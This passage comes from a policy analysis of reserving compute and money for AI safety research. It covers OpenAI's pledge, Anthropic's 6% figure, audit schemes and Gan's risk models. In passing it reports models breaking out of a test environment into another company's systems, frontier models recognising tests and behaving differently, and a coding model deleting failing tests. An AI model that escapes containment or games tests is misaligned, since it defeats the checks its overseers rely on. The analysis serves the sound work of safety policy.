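OpenAI has published another 20% figure, which is easy to confuse with the pledge. In August 2026, after some of its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models in training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says this monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (inference means running a model, as opposed to training it). If the monitored inference made up a quarter of OpenAI's total compute, the monitoring would use about 5% of the total. The actual share is unknown because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on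 its new AI safety monitoring* points out, OpenAI did not say how much of its compute it monitors. The monitoring is also an ongoing part of operating models more safely, not research into why they misbehave.

The following month, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that OpenAI invests heavily in a range of approaches to alignment, but he didn't give an amount. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) also described progress in alignment as "very intertwined with general AI progress." One example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to steer a model's training and was also key to making early AI assistants. Another was reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, which became possible only once capability researchers had built models that reason in writing. Both examples support the decision to mix safety researchers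 with everyone else, but they also mean that OpenAI could count much of its ordinary research as alignment if it wanted to reach a target.

A separate disclosure from that month shows how quickly OpenAI reassigns chips. The company had tightened security on work with Astra, a model that might have been dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocations to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The restriction therefore freed little compute, because other researchers had projects waiting. Alignment teams would have to compete with other teams for such chips unless a rule gave them first claim.

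The same disclosure suggests that a safety share can be measured. OpenAI sorted its chip allocations by type of model, week by week, and reported that most of the Astra-class experiments in an earlier period tested safety and security improvements. Extending this to the whole company would require some debatable judgments, but Anthropic has published an estimate of its own safety share.

### What a public program would inherit

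OpenAI clearly specified only one of the five parts of a reserved share, the fraction. A government could make the same mistake with any of the other four, and legislation would fix some of these mistakes more easily than others.

The base is the easiest part to fix, because a legislature can reserve a share of each year's compute. If it writes a dollar amount into law instead, it could repeat OpenAI's mistake without noticing. Reserving $100 million of a $500 million research budget for alignment sets aside 20%, but if the budget triples, the same amount is only 6.7%. Congress could raise the amount in its yearly spending laws, whereas OpenAI's base was fixed permanently. A fixed amount does protect alignment funding when a budget shrinks. If the program were cut to $250 million, a reserved $100 million would be 40% of the budget, while a 20% share would be only $50 million. A cautious drafter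 could require the larger of the fixed amount and the percentage.

A law could also require the program to deliver the share every year, or every quarter for compute. OpenAI set no milestones within its four years, so it could always answer a complaint about one year by pointing to the years ahead. Fixed deadlines would take away some flexibility from a young team that needs time to hire before it can use its chips.

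Defining which work counts is harder. A public program's director would have the same reason as OpenAI's executives to read "alignment" broadly, especially with a large cybersecurity bill to pay. A statute can reserve the money for alignment research and exclude misuse filters, but someone would still have to apply that definition to hundreds of projects, many of which make a model both more capable and better behaved.

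Critics of fixed shares can also find support in this case. OpenAI chose its 20% before it knew what the research would need, and within a year its leaders preferred a different kind of safety work. A binding share tied to one team would have kept the chips there anyway. But managers mostly need the freedom to choose among alignment projects, and a program can give them that without cutting the total. OpenAI could have disbanded the team, moved its researchers next to the people training new models, and still given alignment projects across the company 20% of its compute, with published figures to prove it.

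Enforcement was the weakest part of the pledge. The executives who made it also set the quarterly budgets and decided on requests for extra chips, and the team could not appeal to anyone outside that group. The director of a government laboratory would have the same control over its machines by default. A statute would limit the director's control over money, because federal officials may not lawfully spend an appropriation, the legal permission to commit public money, on anything other than its purpose. Congress could also require the laboratory to report the actual percentage each quarter, which the senators could not compel OpenAI to do by letter.

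The Superalignment team was short of chips, and Congress might not prevent a similar shortage by appropriating money. A law that reserved $60 million for alignment research could pay for excellent researchers who then have to wait behind the capability teams for time on a shared cluster, or use the machines that nobody else wants. To prevent that, the law would have to guarantee time on comparable hardware or let the team rent its own. Renting would help little if the researchers needed to study a secret model that could not leave the government's computers.

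## Counting the share: what qualifies as safety work and who checks

Even if a law guarantees an alignment team a fifth of a government laboratory's best chips, somebody still has to decide which jobs may run on them. A director who decides alone can meet the share by renaming projects that the laboratory already planned to run. What counts as safety work also affects the downside of reserving a share. In Gan's model, committing to a fixed safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside unless that research also advances capability, which much of it does.

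### Projects that fit under both labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings and helped create the first AI assistants, is the best-known case of work that could count as either alignment or product development. A company that applies it to its next product could honestly record the work as alignment, since it makes the model more likely to do what users want. A narrower rule would count only research into how the method fails, such as when raters approve a convincing wrong answer, and would treat routine use as product development.

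Scalable oversight, research on how to help people judge work they could not check unaided, raises the same difficulty. More accurate feedback gives a model less opportunity to learn to fool its raters, but it also makes the model more useful, which may bring the next, more dangerous model sooner.

Interpretability research, the study of the computations inside a model, is often hard to label because its uses can change later. A tool that locates the source of a deceptive answer might later help an engineer find out why a training run has stalled. Nobody can know this when the team submits the job, so a correct label may become wrong within months.

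Testing for dangerous capabilities can turn into capability research. To find out whether a model could break into a hospital's network, testers have to draw out its best performance, so they build better hacking tools for it and write realistic exercises. The test is safety research, but if another team then trains a model on the exercises, that training is capability research.

Misuse filters and monitors rarely make a model more capable, but they are part of operating it, and the compute they use grows with the activity they monitor. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analyzed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026 and found that its real-time monitor had blocked about 0.002% of them. If a laboratory doubles the number of agents doing capability research, it roughly doubles the compute it needs to monitor them. A program that counted monitoring toward its safety share would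 get credit for expanding capability research.

Whether a program complies can depend on how it counts mixed projects, which improve both safety and capability. Suppose the hypothetical government laboratory spends $15 million of its $300 million in research compute on projects that only improve safety, $60 million on mixed projects, and $225 million on capability alone. The safety share is 5% if mixed projects don't count and 25% if they count in full. Half credit, similar to the partial credit the European Union has given in counting climate spending, makes it 15%. A director with a 20% target would have a reason to prefer full credit, because it is the only one of these rules under which the laboratory meets the target.

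### A rule that people will try to get around

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set out requirements for a usable definition. They want to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that companies spend on capability, so limiting the activities the definition covers must slow progress, even when companies adjust or re-describe their projects to escape the limit. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how the definition classifies a project, even if they disagree about how much the project helps capability.

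They point out that a very simple definition, which counts everything an AI company does as capability work, passes all three tests. They prefer a narrower one, partly because it lets companies use the remaining compute to improve safety. In unclear cases, they would rather count a harmless project as capability work than misclassify a capability project. Dean and Larsen also err on the side of overcounting, by treating any job that improves capability as capability work.

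Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exemption for narrow safety work if their definition proves too hard to apply. That would work for a limit on capability research, but not for a reserved share, because no work would be left to count toward the share.

The strict rule also excludes some of the most valuable alignment research. If a team finds a way to stop a coding model from deleting failing tests, and the model then repairs more programs, the whole project counts as capability research. A team that depended on reserved compute would therefore have a reason to avoid work that makes models more useful.

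Even so, the strict rule is probably better for a reservation. A method that makes models both safer and more useful already has sponsors elsewhere in the laboratory and can compete for unreserved chips. Research that only improves safety has no such sponsors, so it most needs the reservation. Under the strict rule, the reported share will understate how much a program does for safety, so the program should also report its mixed projects separately.

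Westover and Sheffield would not worry much about how the definition classifies jobs that use little compute. This makes auditing easier, because an auditor can concentrate on the largest jobs. This approach works less well for a share of money, because an experiment that uses little compute may represent a year of a researcher's salary.

### Why test scores don't settle the question

*Safetywashing* (2024) gives a strong reason not to count a project as safety work whenever it raises a model's score on a safety benchmark, even though that rule might avoid arguments about labels. The paper combined models' results on ordinary capability benchmarks into a single score and compared it with their results on safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability and the amount of compute used in training. On such a benchmark, a developer can report progress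 in safety simply by training a bigger model.

The results varied by subject:

| Relation to general capability | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Safety scores rise strongly with capability | Alignment, scalable oversight, truthfulness, resistance to fixed sets of misleading inputs |
| Weak relation | Bias, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), resistance to attacks that adapt to the model |
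| Safety scores fall as capability rises | Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), risk of help with weapons |

A better score in the last two groups is more convincing evidence of safety work, because a stronger model would not produce it automatically. But funding only those subjects would leave out alignment itself. A high correlation shows that a benchmark cannot separate safety progress from capability progress, but not that every project on the subject is capability research labeled as safety. *Safetywashing* also calls alignment theory a counterproductive guide for research, but these correlations cannot support a claim that broad.

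In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) think that safety may be harder to speed up than capability because it is harder to measure. They also note that frontier models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and adjust their behavior, so a test can understate how often they misbehave in real use. A program that paid for benchmark gains could therefore reward a model for recognizing the benchmark. Counting inputs such as chips and salaries doesn't show whether the research succeeded, but a model can't improve the count by behaving well in a test.

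### Anthropic's 6%

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work accounted for about 6% of its research and development compute. The company totaled its compute use for the week of July 13 to 20 and divided the research part by purpose. According to EconoTimes, it also discussed possible uses for such figures, including reserving resources for safety work.

What the 6% means depends on how Anthropic defines safety work, and EconoTimes reports the percentage without explaining how jobs were classified. If half of that compute went to projects that also improve capability, Dean and Larsen's rule would reduce the share to 3%. The figure also covers only one week, so a big training run that started on July 14 would have lowered it, and a round of testing before a release would have raised it. Anthropic calls the numbers a snapshot and expects them to shift if companies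 coordinate to slow down.

Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute is reasonable, because a team that studies the inside of a small model may need many researchers and few chips. So 6% of research compute could correspond to a much larger share of the research staff. But the caveat will matter less as AI systems do more of the research, because their work is counted as compute rather than payroll. Anthropic estimated that Claude, its AI model, led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, IT之家 reports.

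The amount of compute needed to raise safety's share from 6% to the third that Bengio and colleagues asked for depends on where that compute comes from. The table starts with 100 units of research compute, 6 of them for safety.

| Way of reaching one third | Safety | Other research | Total | Safety compute multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 94 | 100 | — |
| Move compute from other research | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 | 5.6 |
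| Add new compute for safety | 47 | 94 | 141 | 7.8 |
| Cut other research and leave safety alone | 6 | 12 | 18 | 1 |

Adding compute takes a larger multiple because each new unit also increases the total. It may still be easier for a company that is growing quickly. If Anthropic's research compute grows as fast as its spending on compute, about fourfold a year, the extra 41 units amount to about three months of growth. In the last row, the laboratory reaches a third without doing any more safety research, so a report on a reserved share should give the amount of compute as well as the percentage.

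Bengio and colleagues asked that a third of research spending, including salaries, go to safety. A company that employs many safety researchers but gives them few chips would be closer to that target than it appears in the table.

### A scheme for verified disclosures

Anthropic chose its own week and its own categories. Dean and Larsen's disclosure scheme would make companies' figures comparable.

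A company would first log every job that runs on its chips, with the number of GPU-hours and the type of chip. For a research job, the log would also identify the owner, the code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started, since one agent can launch many experiments. For customers' use of a model, the log would record whether the results feed into later training, and it would include the text of the exchange unless the company had agreed not to keep it. For a monitoring job, the log would identify the work being monitored, so that an auditor could count the monitoring of capability research as capability research.

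The company would then convert the hours on all its chips into one unit, such as H100-hours. If a newer chip does 2.5 times the work of an H100, 1,000 hours on it count as 2,500 H100-hours. The ratios have to be public, because a company could make its safety share look larger by setting a low ratio for the chips its capability teams use.

AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work. Dean and Larsen concede that the distinction is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases. They think the exact line matters little as long as companies can't use internal non-capability compute in ways that bring large capability gains. The company would also estimate its idle compute, so that the categories add up to its total compute.

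It would publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, chosen so that a project with twice the compute is twice as likely to appear. If 10% of the compute in that category were mislabeled, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabeled project about 96% of the time. If only 2% were mislabeled, the chance would fall to about 45%, though repeated samples would raise it. Someone would still have to recognize from the description that the project was mislabeled.

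Finally, a third-party auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, then move to financial filings or a dedicated regulation with real penalties. Executives who could be liable for a wrong number would probably check it more carefully.

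Dean and Larsen illustrate the scheme with a company before and after it moves compute away from capability research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Misuse filters | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capability research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

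Customer use that feeds into training counts as capability, so the capability total falls from 66% to 20%. Non-capability research rises from 4% to 11% of all compute, and from about 6% to about 37% of research compute. The starting 6% is close to what Anthropic reported for itself. The company would pass the one-third mark while less than tripling its non-capability research, because capability research shrinks so much.

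However, Westover and Sheffield's non-capability category includes narrow product development as well as safety research, so a company could fill it with work on a better billing assistant. To use these accounts to check a reserved share, an auditor would have to pick out the safety research from the non-capability jobs and, if the reservation is for alignment, separate alignment from the rest of safety.

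Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version of their scheme is robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would be under heavy pressure to misreport. The main dangers are capability work on uncounted machines, mislabeled capability work, deception by executives, and concealment by staff without their leaders' knowledge. Reports could also become distorted without anyone lying, as teams learn which descriptions get their jobs approved. Dean and Larsen argue that additional measures could limit error to about 6% even under significant pressure.

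That may be accurate enough for a cap on capability research but too coarse for a safety share. If the error is six percentage points of all compute, a company that reports 20% for capability research can be distinguished from one at 66%, but a company that reports 11% for non-capability research could really be at 5%. Nobody has tested the scheme at a frontier company under such pressure. Dean and Larsen, who published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, say they are not very confident in any given detail.

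### Who can check

An auditor has to establish that the logs are complete and the labels are right. Completeness is partly an engineering problem. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as suitable for verification because inspectors can measure operations per second, memory and the connections between machines, and because only a few companies have large amounts of it. It describes the amount and allocation of compute as verifiable now or in the near future.

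*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a method by which the operator of a computing cluster could prove to an outside party that no undeclared jobs ran on it. The outside party checks that the operator could not have tampered with the evidence and that the operator's claims are consistent with each other. The method does not establish whether the declared jobs were allowed, so an operator could accurately report the chips and hours used for a training run but mislabel it as alignment research.

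To check whether a project labeled as safety work qualifies, an auditor has to read the code, ask the researchers what they were testing and see what other teams did with the results. Companies have reasons to resist this scrutiny. Chan and colleagues rate figures on the distribution of compute as highly sensitive, because they reveal a company's resources and research productivity to its competitors. They suggest that governments collect such figures confidentially and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. An industry total would not show which company had cut its safety research, so checking a share reserved at each company would require confidential figures for each one.

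The outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to admit would have access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, but a recent review shows that such access has limits. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

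METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. An audit of a safety share could work the same way. The public would see the percentage and the auditor's opinion, but would have to trust the auditor about the projects behind the number. That trust is harder to justify when a laboratory chooses and pays its own auditor and can end the arrangement.

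For a public program, a legislature could appoint the auditor and guarantee access by law. The auditor should be able to reclassify a project, and the program should have to make up any resulting shortfall in the safety share in the next period. Otherwise, the director can acknowledge the finding and change nothing. In a classified program, the auditor would also need a security clearance.

### Doing the same for money

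Much of the compute scheme also applies to a reserved share of money. An accountant can list all expenses, sort them by purpose and publish the totals. Dollars need no conversion into a common unit. Chan and colleagues think separating a company's compute costs from its labor costs is straightforward, since companies already track research spending for their budgets and taxes. Personnel departments also know how many people work on each team.

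Researchers' time is harder to divide than GPU-hours. Logs usually show which jobs a chip ran, but a researcher may spend the morning on a deception test and the afternoon improving a coding model. If that researcher costs $500,000 a year and spends three days in five on safety, the program should count $300,000. Counting whole teams is simpler, but a director could then easily raise the share by moving capability researchers into a team with "safety" in its name.

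Chan and colleagues propose software that uses AI to categorize what researchers do on their screens. They developed the idea to track how automation changes research, but an accountant could use the same records to split salaries between safety and other work. The software would need the same definition of safety work as the compute log. It would miss time researchers spend thinking away from the computer, and employees may object to the surveillance. A monthly estimate signed by each researcher would be cheaper and less intrusive, but also easier to skew toward the answer management wanted.

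A laboratory's reported safety spending depends on how it divides its overheads, which do not belong naturally to any one kind of research. The hypothetical laboratory spends $700 million on compute, $200 million on research staff and $100 million on overheads. Suppose its safety teams account for $40 million of the staff costs and use $18 million of compute, for a direct cost of $58 million. If the laboratory divides overheads in proportion to staff costs, it assigns a fifth of them to safety and reports $78 million. If it divides them in proportion to compute, it assigns only about $2.6 million to safety and reports $60.6 million. If a law required $70 million for safety, the laboratory would comply under the first method but fall about $9 million short under the second, even though the research was the same.

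Either method is defensible, because researchers need offices and chips account for much of the cost of security and power. A drafter could fix the method in advance or apply the share to direct costs only. The second option would leave the laboratory $12 million short, and it would have to pay for more research rather than assign more of the building to the safety team.

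## How large the share should be and what it should be taken from

Once a program can count its safety work, it has to decide how much to do and which other activity to take the compute from. The proposals for a fifth, a quarter or a third are based on judgment or analogy. Gan instead derives shares from a model in which safety research has a cost and an effect, so a reader can see how each assumption changes the share.

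### A model of one laboratory

The model covers a single AI laboratory during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI outperforms human scientists in every field. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months. The laboratory's compute doubles every six months, with 50% going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

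Capability advances with the square root of the compute used for capability research:

pace = research productivity × √(capability share × total compute)

Halving the share that goes to capability research slows progress to 71% of its full pace rather than 50%. Research productivity rises tenfold over the period because better models help with the work, so at full speed the laboratory needs about 15 months for the first half of the capability gain and three for the second.

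The hazard is the chance per month that people permanently lose control of AI, if they haven't already. Part of it comes from having a powerful model in use and adds up month by month. The rest comes from training a stronger model and depends on how much capability rises, however long that takes. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies both kinds of hazard by e^(−S). Each month the stock grows by

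0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%))

The first ½ stands for what the laboratory learns without dedicated compute, for example by studying models it has already deployed. A year of safety research at the 5% share adds about 1.03 to the stock, which cuts every later hazard to 36% of what it would have been. Returns diminish quickly, so tripling the safety share to 15% speeds up learning by only 37%.

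The regulator must choose a split that stays within two limits. In the main comparisons, customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. No level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

### What a third would do

Suppose the laboratory raises safety's share to a third and takes all the extra compute from capability research. If that means a third of research compute, which is 55% of the total, safety gets 18.3% of the total and capability research gets 36.7%. Capability research then runs at √(36.7 ÷ 50), or about 86% of its former pace. If it means a third of all compute, safety gets 33.3%, capability research gets 21.7%, and capability research runs at about 66% of its former pace.

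The laboratory finishes only 1.8 months later in the first case and 5 months later in the second, because compute keeps growing and a slowed laboratory has more of it when it reaches each later level. The table shows the results of Gan's equations for both splits and the largest constant safety share that customers could fund within the 11.5% limit.

| Split | Capability | Safety | Customers | Finish | Risk if full speed means 75% | Risk if full speed means 25% |
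|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | Month 18 | 75% | 25% |
| Third of research compute | 36.7% | 18.3% | 45% | Month 19.8 | 47% | 12% |
| Third of all compute | 21.7% | 33.3% | 45% | Month 23 | 24% | 6% |
| Customers pay | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | Month 18 | 58% | 16% |

Either version of the one-third share would exceed the limit on lost services, because better models would reach customers late. The best share depends heavily on that limit. The constant safety share that holds up best across different assumptions is about 15% of all compute with a limit of 11.5%, about 30% with a limit of 34.5%, and about 42% with a limit of 69%. So to set the share, a legislature has to assess the danger and decide how much useful service it would give up.

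These risks are results of a scenario, not estimates of the real danger. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which strict regulation lowers the risk to 40%. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk by the same amount, and therefore assumes that safety research works rather well. If it were a quarter as productive and the dangers were otherwise the same, the risk would be 98% at full speed and 97% with a safety share of about 15%.

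### Taking it from customers or from capability research

Moving a percentage point of compute from capability research to safety removes about 25% more hazard than moving it from customers. The laboratory reaches each dangerous level slightly later and knows more when it gets there. But the move delays the end of the takeoff period by about three days, so customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will release when it is finished.

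The better source of safety compute usually depends on how much a delay would hurt customers. If they could use all the released compute immediately, a delay would hurt them a lot, and it is better to take the safety compute from them directly. If the released chips would sit idle, perhaps because the laboratory built them for training, a delay would do little harm, and some of the safety compute should come from capability research as well. In Gan's baseline, the better choice changes when customers' share of compute after the takeoff period reaches 63.5%.

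If a laboratory already devotes more than 64% of its compute to research, extra safety compute should come from capability research, however much compute customers can use, because a further percentage point of research adds so little speed. Anthropic's filing shows that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. If all of that was research, Anthropic was above the threshold. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the company's research share could be below 64%.

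When capability research gets less than 42% of the compute, taking compute for safety from customers sacrifices less than taking it from capability research, even if customers could never use the released chips. The hypothetical government laboratory uses 57% of its compute to run models for other agencies, so if safety gets 5%, capability research gets 38%. That is below the threshold, so the rule would take any additional compute for safety from the agencies.

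Taking the share from customers might be sensible if they mostly use the AI models to draft letters, but it might be a bad idea if one of them uses the models to detect cyberattacks. The calculation doesn't distinguish between these uses because it values all services by the same square-root formula. Under a formula in which losses rise faster as customers give up more, the share should come from capability research in every case. A secret laboratory with no customers can only take it from capability research.

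### Early, constant or rising shares

The constant share of 14.8% lowers the modeled risk from 75% to 58%. Gan finds that the same total sacrifice by customers reduces the risk more if the laboratory does the safety work early. The best schedule tested starts with more than a third of compute on safety and steps down to 5% by the halfway point in capability. It lowers the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the milder scenario. A much simpler schedule, with about a quarter of compute on safety for the first 12 months and 5% after that, lowers the 75% risk to 52%.

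Early research is worth more because nearly all of the hazard is still to come. Customers also lose less when the laboratory takes a given percentage of their compute early, because it has fewer chips and weaker models then.

The plans by Lifland and colleagues and by ptd instead raise the share over time. Some older economic growth models also support a rising share, because richer people gain less from extra consumption and care relatively more about survival. Gan's model counts services equally at every date and assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. It also assumes that researchers learn as much from a 5% share of 1,000 chips as from a 5% share of 8,000. If learning depended on the amount of compute instead, there would be less reason to hurry.

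The best share depends heavily on whether AI will later make alignment research far more productive, as OpenAI hoped when it planned an automated alignment researcher. In Gan's model, the best safety share could rise relative to customers' share only if safety productivity more than tripled during the takeoff period. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds that the best course is often to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly, which would leave time for safety work with the most capable models. That plan requires the pause to actually happen, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before the next one replaces it.

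A legislature may want to fix one share before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan tried 13 sets of assumptions about how well it works. In the ten where safety research doesn't speed up capability, a constant share chosen in advance came within 0.3 percentage points of the best constant share chosen with full knowledge. But a program that never varies its share would still miss the roughly seven points it could gain by starting early.

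In the other three sets, safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as capability compute does, and the loss from choosing the share in advance can reach nearly six points. The fixed share hardly becomes more dangerous, but because safety work also brings better models to customers sooner, the regulator could have set a much larger safety share if it had waited. A law that fixes the share would do well to require a review once auditors have measured how much the program's safety work speeds up capability.

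### When several developers race

Regulating laboratories that are racing each other is harder than controlling a single one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that each gain from arriving first and bear only part of the danger they create. In this model, requiring all three to put 25% of their compute into safety lowers the risk from 75% to 54%. The risk falls to 4% if a common rule instead sets the amount of capability research they do at the level best for the group.

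The second rule is so strict that it nearly halts capability research. It stretches the 18 months to 69, which by the paper's formula would leave capability research with less than 0.1% of compute. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about moderate limits, but it does suggest that a reserved share can't make up for very fast progress.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed makes a firm more likely to be first to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, but also more likely to cause a catastrophe. As more firms join, each puts a larger fraction of its resources into speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect the result to do more harm than good,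 because a rival's catastrophe would hit them anyway.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on the number of firms. When there are few firms, one with more resources may be able to pursue both speed and safety, according to an account from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the model's authors work. A government that hands out compute without reserving any for safety could therefore help or do harm.

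A firm that can credibly commit to spending more on safety also leads its rivals to slow down, and a public project that puts safety first can have a similar effect. These results favor binding a public program by law, since rivals would have little reason to react to a promise that the program's director could drop. They don't show how large the share should be. In Gan's racing model, rivals only partly match one laboratory's slowdown.

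The public project could also make the race more dangerous. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that subsidies that close the gap between competitors can lead them to cut corners on safety if safety measures greatly reduce performance. A developer with a large lead can do more for safety and still win. A government laboratory that caught up with a private leader might push that company to take more risks, even if the laboratory itself reserved a generous share of its resources for safety.

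### How much the danger could justify

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the whole economy rather than a laboratory. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year of GDP per head. Jones then relates spending to three quantities:

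risk spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 years of consumption for the value of a life, the calculation gives spending of about 1.8% of GDP.

Jones's full model gives larger numbers. Its baseline has a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. He also ran the model 10 million times with varied inputs, and the best level averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. These results place no value on future generations.

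The baseline figure looks too high by the paper's own standard. With GDP of about $85,000 a head, spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each person roughly $134,000. That spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The model uses ten years' income as one unit when calculating the effect of the spending, but uses single years of consumption when calculating the value of a life.

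Counted consistently, even the first 1% of GDP would cost about $8,500 per person over the decade and bring a benefit of about $3,400. If the risk is higher, there is again a case for large spending. With a 5% risk, the lower of the median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the first 1% of GDP would be worth about twice its cost, assuming the whole risk fell within the decade.

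*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) similarly finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if the most optimistic AI experts are right about its size. But it assumes the money would remove the danger completely, so the 10% figure measures what safety would be worth, not what research can deliver.

One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, as Gilson (2026) notes in an interview with Jones for Stanford's business school. That is over 300 times the budget of the hypothetical laboratory, so arguments of this kind can't settle whether the laboratory should give safety 15% or 33%. They do suggest that the total is too small, and Jones proposes a tax on AI chips as one way to pay for more. But in some of his results the right amount of extra money is zero, because spending it wouldn't reduce the risk,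 however valuable the lives are.

### Whether safety researchers could use it

Critics of large shares often argue that too few people can do good alignment research. Some safety work is also cheap. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, another nonprofit evaluator, at $5 million and $15 million. A large company might pay $25 million to do the same tests, about a thousandth of the post's low estimate for the cost of training GPT-6. People at AI companies told the post's author that most of the burden was complexity and personnel. A program that reserved a fifth of a training budget that size for testing alone would have more money than it could spend.

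Reserving a third of a research budget for safety is less strange when considered per researcher. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory pays $500,000 for each of its 400 researchers, and 80 of them work on safety with $18 million of compute a year. To give safety a third of both staff and research compute, the laboratory would need 53 more safety researchers and $82 million more compute. Each safety researcher would then have about $750,000 of compute a year instead of $225,000, a large increase that would only match what each capability researcher would have.

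Finding those 53 people might still take years. The front-loaded schedule in Gan's model goes from 5% to more than a third at once, so a program following it would have to recruit before the takeoff period began. AI agents may ease the shortage, but the program would still need people who can tell whether the agents' alignment research is any good.

Alignment research may also be limited more by ideas than by chips. Gan's baseline assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute. If nine tenths of it needed none, tripling the safety share would speed up learning by about 7% rather than 37%. Slowing capability research would then be the better way to get safety, because it gives people more time to think before dangerous models arrive.

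Whether a program should reserve compute or money depends on the research. Lifland and colleagues note that some safety agendas need a great deal of compute, either for experiments in advance or for better monitoring of models in use. For other agendas, a program could reserve money to pay theorists.

### Minimums that become maximums, and money that changes places

Managers might plausibly treat a required minimum as a maximum, but no AI developer has yet worked under a binding share, so there is no direct evidence. The effect would do the most harm if the minimum were low. Under a rule requiring 5% of research compute, a company that already gives safety about 6% could cut back and still comply.

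A high minimum does less harm if it also becomes the maximum. If a rule had held OpenAI to exactly the 20% of its compute that it promised, the Superalignment team would probably have been much better off.

A program may be at its minimum safety share because it did much of the safety work earlier. In Gan's best schedule, the share falls to the 5% floor halfway through and stays there for this reason. An outsider who saw only the current share couldn't distinguish that plan from a director doing the least the law allows. A legislature could also ask for the cumulative total, and for a written reason whenever the program stays at the minimum.

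Reserved money can also replace money that a program would have spent anyway. If the hypothetical laboratory already spends $18 million on safety compute and a law reserves $60 million, the gain is $42 million. If the law reserves only 5% of research compute, or $15 million, there is no gain.

A company can offset a grant for safety research more easily than a required share of spending. Suppose a government gives a company $18 million for safety research, and the company moves $18 million of its own safety money to capability research. The accounts will show that the grant paid for safety, but the company will do no more safety research than before and will build stronger models sooner. Requiring the company to spend a set share of its total research budget on safety would prevent this if that share was higher than the one it already spent.

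Outside funders can also shift their money. If the government gives a university group $10 million and a donor then withdraws $10 million, the group is back where it started, and safety research gains only if the donor spends that money on safety work the government won't support.

A legislature can limit displacement by recording what a program spent on safety before the law and requiring it to maintain that spending in addition to the new money. The previous year's spending is an imperfect baseline because a laboratory might have doubled its safety budget without any law, for example if its model had just broken out of a test environment.

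## What public programs now give safety research in money and machine time

A law that requires a program to maintain its past safety spending needs a figure for that spending. Governments publish the budgets of their AI safety institutes, but they rarely add up what all their agencies spend on safety research. Figures for the supercomputer time given to this research are even rarer.

### American money

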